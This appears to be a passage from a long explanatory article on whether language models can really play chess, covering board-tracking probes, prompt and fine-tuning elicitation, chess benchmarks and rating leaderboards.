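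One reader suggested that random openings might push any game toward an even result. Karvonen checked by playing two levels of Stockfish against each other, and the stronger one scored 81.2% with or without 20 random moves, so the drop was specific to the language model.

Karvonen acknowledges in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024) that the vector restored only about half of the lost performance. A better method might recover the rest, or the model may really be unable to handle strange positions. This result bears on Carlini's two explanations for why absurd game histories hurt gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which are that the model imitates weak players or that it loses track of the board. In Karvonen's small model, imitation explains a good part of the drop, and losing track of the board could explain the rest.

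### From the small model to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

Karvonen's results show that learning to predict the text of chess games is enough to produce a model of the board, even in a network far smaller than any commercial language model. They refute the general argument that a next-move predictor can't have one. They don't show that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has one, because it was trained on all kinds of text, split into tokens instead of single characters. Outsiders also couldn't check directly, because the model was available only through OpenAI's service, which didn't let them read or edit its activations.

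Outsiders can observe only the model's play, which is at least what one would expect if it tracked the board. A user in Slatton's thread deliberately made awkward moves and gave pieces away to create chaos, and the model played the whole game without an illegal move. It had eventually made one in the same user's previous game, which was played normally. Slatton also noticed that after the model blundered, it could still predict the Stockfish move that exploited the blunder. It's hard to see how it could do this without some information about the new position. The most likely explanation seems to be that the model tracks the board mostly correctly but occasionally fails.

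### Evidence for shallow learning

A reader of Dynomight's first post brought up a 2024 study publicised by MIT, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those turns contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut the models' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The study shows that a model can give valid turns almost every time on ordinary routes while its internal map is badly wrong. A 99.7% legal-move rate in normal games therefore can't settle whether a chess-playing model tracks the board.

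Tang makes a related argument about models trained on chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, only on positions paired with their best moves. The best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on chess games and writing (it is unrelated to Karvonen's model), found it in 27.9%. Tang concludes that impressive puzzle scores largely reflect pattern matching, since a tiny model that can do nothing except puzzles can achieve them.

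How often KinGPT made legal moves also depended on its training data. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time on the test puzzles. A version trained on 54,681 positions from games between copies of Stockfish did so 28.3% of the time. The second version generalised poorly to the puzzles, but it had about 240 times fewer training positions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind or the amount of data caused the difference. KinGPT is also given the board position directly, so its results are better evidence about learning the rules and tactics of chess than about following a game.

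In the Hacker News thread, one commenter proposed testing the model's understanding directly by giving it 1,000 random legal positions, unlike any in its training data, and checking whether it still made legal moves. Others objected that even grandmasters struggle to judge bizarre positions. The user hyperpape agreed, but replied that a player rated 1200 could easily tell which moves were legal.

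Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, ran a test much like this on chat models. They gave each model positions in FEN and asked for the strongest move in each. There were three kinds of position, with 500 of each. The familiar ones had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the less familiar ones, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position in the database. For the least familiar, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

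The models played worse as positions became less familiar, and all of them proposed illegal moves at sharply higher rates. Without extended reasoning, they played no better than random on the strangest positions. This comparison is harsh on the models because Pleiss and colleagues penalised an illegal move as heavily as being checkmated, while their random player chose only from legal moves. A model could therefore match the random player on average and still choose better moves when its moves were legal. The rise in illegal moves is stronger evidence of a failure to generalise, and Pleiss and colleagues also consider it their most robust.

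The test is not direct evidence about Dynomight's winner. Its GPT-3.5 model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which had already broken the rules in nearly all of Acher's games. A FEN prompt also gives the model the position, so it doesn't have to work it out from the moves. A completion model that learned mainly from game records may have had little practice reading FEN. Most of the scattered positions could hardly have come from a real game, so they couldn't be presented as sensible game records instead.

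Newer models had narrowed the gap but not closed it. Pleiss and colleagues found that models improved steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the gains shrank with each generation, most of all on unfamiliar positions. Reasoning helped GPT-5, though each extra reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar positions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same decline in March 2026, at their lowest reasoning settings. The later models that Bhaskar and colleagues rated play ordinary chess well, but those ratings can't show whether the models would still make illegal moves when the pieces are scattered.

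## Does poor play show a missing ability or a badly posed request?

GPT-4o lost badly in Dynomight's first post, but a week later, with a better prompt, it played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On one reading, the chat model already had the skill and the first test failed to bring it out, which AI researchers call elicitation. The opposing view is that an ability that takes so much work to bring out isn't worth much, and that some of the models couldn't play.

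### Hidden skill in ChatGPT

A LessWrong post from 2023 had already argued that the prompts were to blame for ChatGPT's poor chess. People were sharing funny videos in which ChatGPT made one illegal move after another. The post's author gave the GPT-3.5 version a specialised prompt and sent it the full game record at every turn.

With this prompt, ChatGPT checkmated level 1 Stockfish on Lichess (about 850 Elo) on move 22. Against level 2, it was two queens and a rook ahead by move 33, when it tried to capture its own queen. With a conversational prompt, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 14 against level 1. The author estimated that the well-prompted model played at about 1000 Elo and made consistently legal moves for 20 to 30 moves. That estimate is based on only a handful of games, but the effect of the prompt is clear.

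The author later added a note that the post had understated ChatGPT's ability, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at 1800 to 2000. But that is a different model, so its result doesn't show that the chat model played above 1000.

Readers suggested giving ChatGPT the current position in FEN so that it wouldn't have to work out the position from the moves. One reader had already asked it to keep a FEN as it played, and it made its first illegal move on move 7. The reader attributed this to GPT-3.5 having seen few FENs in training. Dynomight's finding about lists of legal moves fits the same pattern.

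### Fine-tuning in the wrong format

If prompts are this unreliable, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on the task and treat its performance afterwards as roughly the best it can do. In 2024 a group in a training programme for AI safety researchers used chess to test whether this method is sound.

They took positions from random points in recorded games and asked gpt-3.5-turbo for the next move. Some prompts gave the whole game so far as one block of moves. Others presented the same moves as a conversation, with the user and the assistant alternating, one move per message. They measured how often the model's move was illegal and its "regret", which is how much worse Stockfish judged the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own choice.

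Small changes to the wording had large effects, often for no obvious reason. Telling the model to play at 2000 Elo did almost nothing, but repeating the instruction after the game record helped a lot. Adding sample answers such as "Bb3" made play much worse. Dynomight had success with examples, but those paired each answer with a game, whereas these samples showed only what a move looks like. Among the prompts that reliably produced something in the form of a chess move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the rate was about 0.25% as Black and 0.1% as White.

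The group then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt. This removed most of the differences among the block prompts, but not the gap between those prompts and the alternating messages. None of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The group concluded that a model's performance after fine-tuning in one format is very weak evidence of what it could do in another. They worried that in safety testing, a developer might fine-tune a model, see it fail at something dangerous and release it, and that many people would then try other prompts.

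Commenters thought the conclusion was too broad. The group might have used too little data, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service might have adjusted only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning can also fail because of something like an unlucky random seed. These objections are reasonable, but they support a narrower version of the same point, that a fine-tuned model can fall short of its best.

One result in the study favours the elicitation reading more directly. With the best prompts, and before any fine-tuning, the chat model's regret was statistically indistinguishable from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. When it managed to make a legal move, the move was about as good. (This comparison flatters the chat model somewhat, because the positions where it broke the rules drop out.)

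### Complaints about Dynomight's tests

Readers of Dynomight's first post suggested many reasons why the models might have played badly. A Hacker News commenter passed on a friend's suspicion that compression had hurt the open models, which Dynomight ran with reduced-precision weights. The commenter admitted that this would not explain o1-mini's poor play. Another asked whether some models would have played better at a temperature other than 0.7, which Dynomight used for all of them. The same commenter wondered whether, if a stray space could ruin a model's play, some other small change might improve it.

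A reader replying to *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, Rauno Arike's summary on LessWrong, objected that Dynomight had given base models an instruction instead of a text to continue. This seems to be the best complaint, because it undermines Dynomight's comparison between base and chat versions of the open models. But it doesn't explain why the chat versions lost too, since they are trained to follow instructions.

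Before the second post appeared, Arike suggested that better prompting might partly close the gap between OpenAI's models. In Karvonen's earlier tests, many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Another reply repeated a claim from Twitter that a little fine-tuning would restore the chat models' skill. The 2024 study gives some support to Willison's doubts about Dynomight's own fine-tuning results, since the outcome of fine-tuning can depend on the format.

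Some readers couldn't reproduce the winning result. One reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lost all six of its games against Stockfish. Someone replied that Dynomight had probably set Stockfish to a lower skill level. Another user suggested that OpenAI might sometimes serve a weakened version of the model, but added that they didn't believe this.

### Does a random opponent make a model play badly?

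In 2024, Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, gave language models the apparently trivial task of beating a player that picks legal moves at random. None of them won a game in the first round of results. Saplin remarked that it was as if the models had no goal of winning.

Commenters on LessWrong discussed what were probably later results from the same project, in which most games were draws and the best model, o1-preview, won 47%. One commenter doubted that these results measured skill, because an opponent's senseless moves might make a model imitate a weak player, as Carlini had suggested of absurd game histories. Another replied that the models had been prompted to play well, and that the training data probably included games in which a good player crushes a random one. The first commenter had never seen a record of such a game and pointed out that OpenAI had filtered its chess data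 by rating. The second quickly found one on Reddit, but found no others in a few minutes of searching and conceded that the first might be right.

There is good evidence that models imitate the skill of the players whose games they continue. Karvonen's skill vector showed this in a small network, and the 2024 study found that gpt-3.5-turbo chose markedly better moves when continuing the games of players rated above 1800 than those of players below 1400. But imitation is a weak explanation for Saplin's results, because Saplin's models received only the current board, not the earlier moves. A strange position might still suggest weak players, but far less clearly than a list of absurd moves would.

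*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) expanded the project to more than 50 models and tested the effect of history directly. Adding the previous moves raised Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini's from 73.3% to 76.7%, counting a draw as half a win. If the random moves had been prompting the models to play badly, showing those moves should have lowered the scores. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in text before answering, so they may be less prone to imitation than the models in the LessWrong exchange. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

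### The case for a missing ability

Models without such training won 0.7% of their games against the random player on average, and 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. Reasoning models won 45%. Kolasani and colleagues also rated some models by playing them against a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of these was o3 at its low reasoning setting, with 758 Elo on the chess.com scale, where the average player has about 611.

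These figures don't prove that most language models can't play chess. One of the models tested was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which won 3.3% of its games against the random player and drew 90%. The same model family nearly matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when given Dynomight's best prompt. The benchmark requires moves in a different notation, such as "e7e5", and provides no game record to continue, so it removes most of what had helped GPT-4o in Dynomight's experiments.

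Someone with the opposing view could accept all of this and say it proves their point. A person who can play chess can do so from a diagram, a list of moves or a spoken description, after a little practice with each. The 2024 study made the same comparison and took the model's failure to adapt as a real difference from human players. One LessWrong participant said they were interested in whether a model could learn chess "the hard way", from the rules and by thinking. By that standard, a skill that appears only when the model continues a familiar kind of text is not the ability in question, however strong the moves are.

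The disagreement is partly about what to call an ability, but benchmarks can separate some of the causes of poor play. In *CHESSQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) asked 15 models 3,500 questions about chess positions, ranging from which moves are legal to who is winning. For two of the models, they also changed the sample answers in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 24.1% to 23.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at 14.5%. When they added a list of where the pieces stood, the scores rose to 31.0% and 23.5%. The list repeats information already in the FEN, so these models had trouble reading the board. Even with the list, both models got more than two thirds of the questions wrong, which is hard to blame on the wording.

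GPT-5 scored 79.3% with extended reasoning and 44.0% without it. With reasoning, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about basic rules but only 40% of those about which side was better and by how much, where guessing would give 20%. Its weakness at judging positions looks like a real gap in ability, but its weakness without reasoning is harder to classify. In 2024 a Hacker News commenter complained that Dynomight's prompt didn't let models reason before answering, since a model can do extra computation only by writing more text. There was little sign at the time that reasoning first would help, and Saplin had found that models did even worse when told to evaluate their options first. The later gains seem to depend on both training models to reason and letting them do so.

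### Do lists of legal moves help?

Dynomight found that listing the legal moves made GPT-4o play worse. Saplin had also wondered about this, and suggested that a list might reduce the game to picking an item.

Kolasani and colleagues tested this by taking away the models' option of asking for the legal moves. Grok 3 Mini's score fell by more than 25 points, to 36.7%. The score for o4-mini fell by about 8 points, from 95.0% to 86.7%, when both versions showed the board as a FEN. That drop is small enough to be chance over 30 games, whereas Grok's probably isn't. The o4-mini comparison comes from an appendix. The main text of the paper instead compares the 86.7% with o4-mini's 73.3% in the standard set-up and treats the difference as an improvement. That comparison is less fair because the standard set-up showed the board as a diagram.

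So the list helped at least one model, contrary to what Dynomight saw. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed. GPT-4o was continuing a game record, and the list interrupted it. Grok had no record to continue, so it had to work out the legal moves from the board, and it lost the game if it failed three times. A prompt change that helps one model may also do little for another. Changing the board format raised o4-mini's score by more than 20 points and Grok's by less than 2.

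### How well models play in late 2026

In August 2025, Google's data science platform Kaggle held an exhibition tournament between leading language models. McShane (2025), in the *Spectator* column *LLM chess*, called the standard of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. In the final, OpenAI's o3 lost its queen on move 12 and still beat Grok 4, which lost its own queen a few moves later. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a network trained to play like a human rated about 1100, and that some lost to random play.

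The best models have since become much stronger. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, gives each model the position as a FEN and as a diagram, along with the full list of moves. A model may retry after an illegal move, but a second one forfeits the game. Engines with known Lichess ratings anchor the scale. These were some of the standings in mid-November 2026:

| Player | Rating | Games | Legal at first try |
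|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high reasoning) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium reasoning) | 1866 | 27 | 97.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Random player | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal reasoning) | 328 | 20 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | 211 | 83.5% |
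| gpt-3.5-turbo | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's top rating is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449, but even the low end would make it a strong club player. Three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best model on the list that doesn't reason before moving. Changing the reasoning setting shifts Gemini 3 Flash's rating by about 1,500 points, but more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 rates between 378 and 523 at every reasoning level from low to the highest, and its lowest rating comes at the second-highest level.

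The ratings also depend heavily on who measures them. Bhaskar and colleagues put GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, but here it gets between 1225 and 1587. The o3 model gets 1334 here and 758 in *LLM CHESS*, though the second rating is for a low reasoning setting and on a different scale.

### Inferring inability from a failed test

Losses are harder to interpret than wins, which show that a model can play under the conditions of the test. A losing model may lack the skill, or it may have been held back by an unfamiliar format, too little room to reason, or a rule that ended the game at its second illegal move. GPT-4o's rating of −53 is below that of a player who moves at random, partly because a model that makes an illegal move one time in six will often forfeit. A fair test of ability would therefore try several formats and report illegal moves separately from bad ones.

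Poor play can still be evidence that a model lacks the ability to play well. Otherwise, no result could count against the explanation that the request was badly posed, because testers can always try another prompt. The evidence is stronger when testers have made a serious effort to get good play, especially when they have used methods that worked on similar models.

How many prompts to try before concluding that a model lacks an ability depends on why someone is asking. A person choosing a model for a product can reasonably reject one that fails with ordinary prompts. Someone trying to establish that a model can't do something dangerous needs much stronger evidence, because other people will keep looking for a prompt that works.

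Even repeated failures can be weak evidence that a model can't play chess. Open Llama models with 70 billion parameters lost in Dynomight's first test, and a later one has a rating of −500 on the Lichess-based leaderboard. They may well be unable to play, but GPT-4o also failed in that test, on that leaderboard and in *LLM CHESS*, yet it could play when prompted with examples and regurgitation. Trying the same methods on the Llama models would be a better test of their ability.
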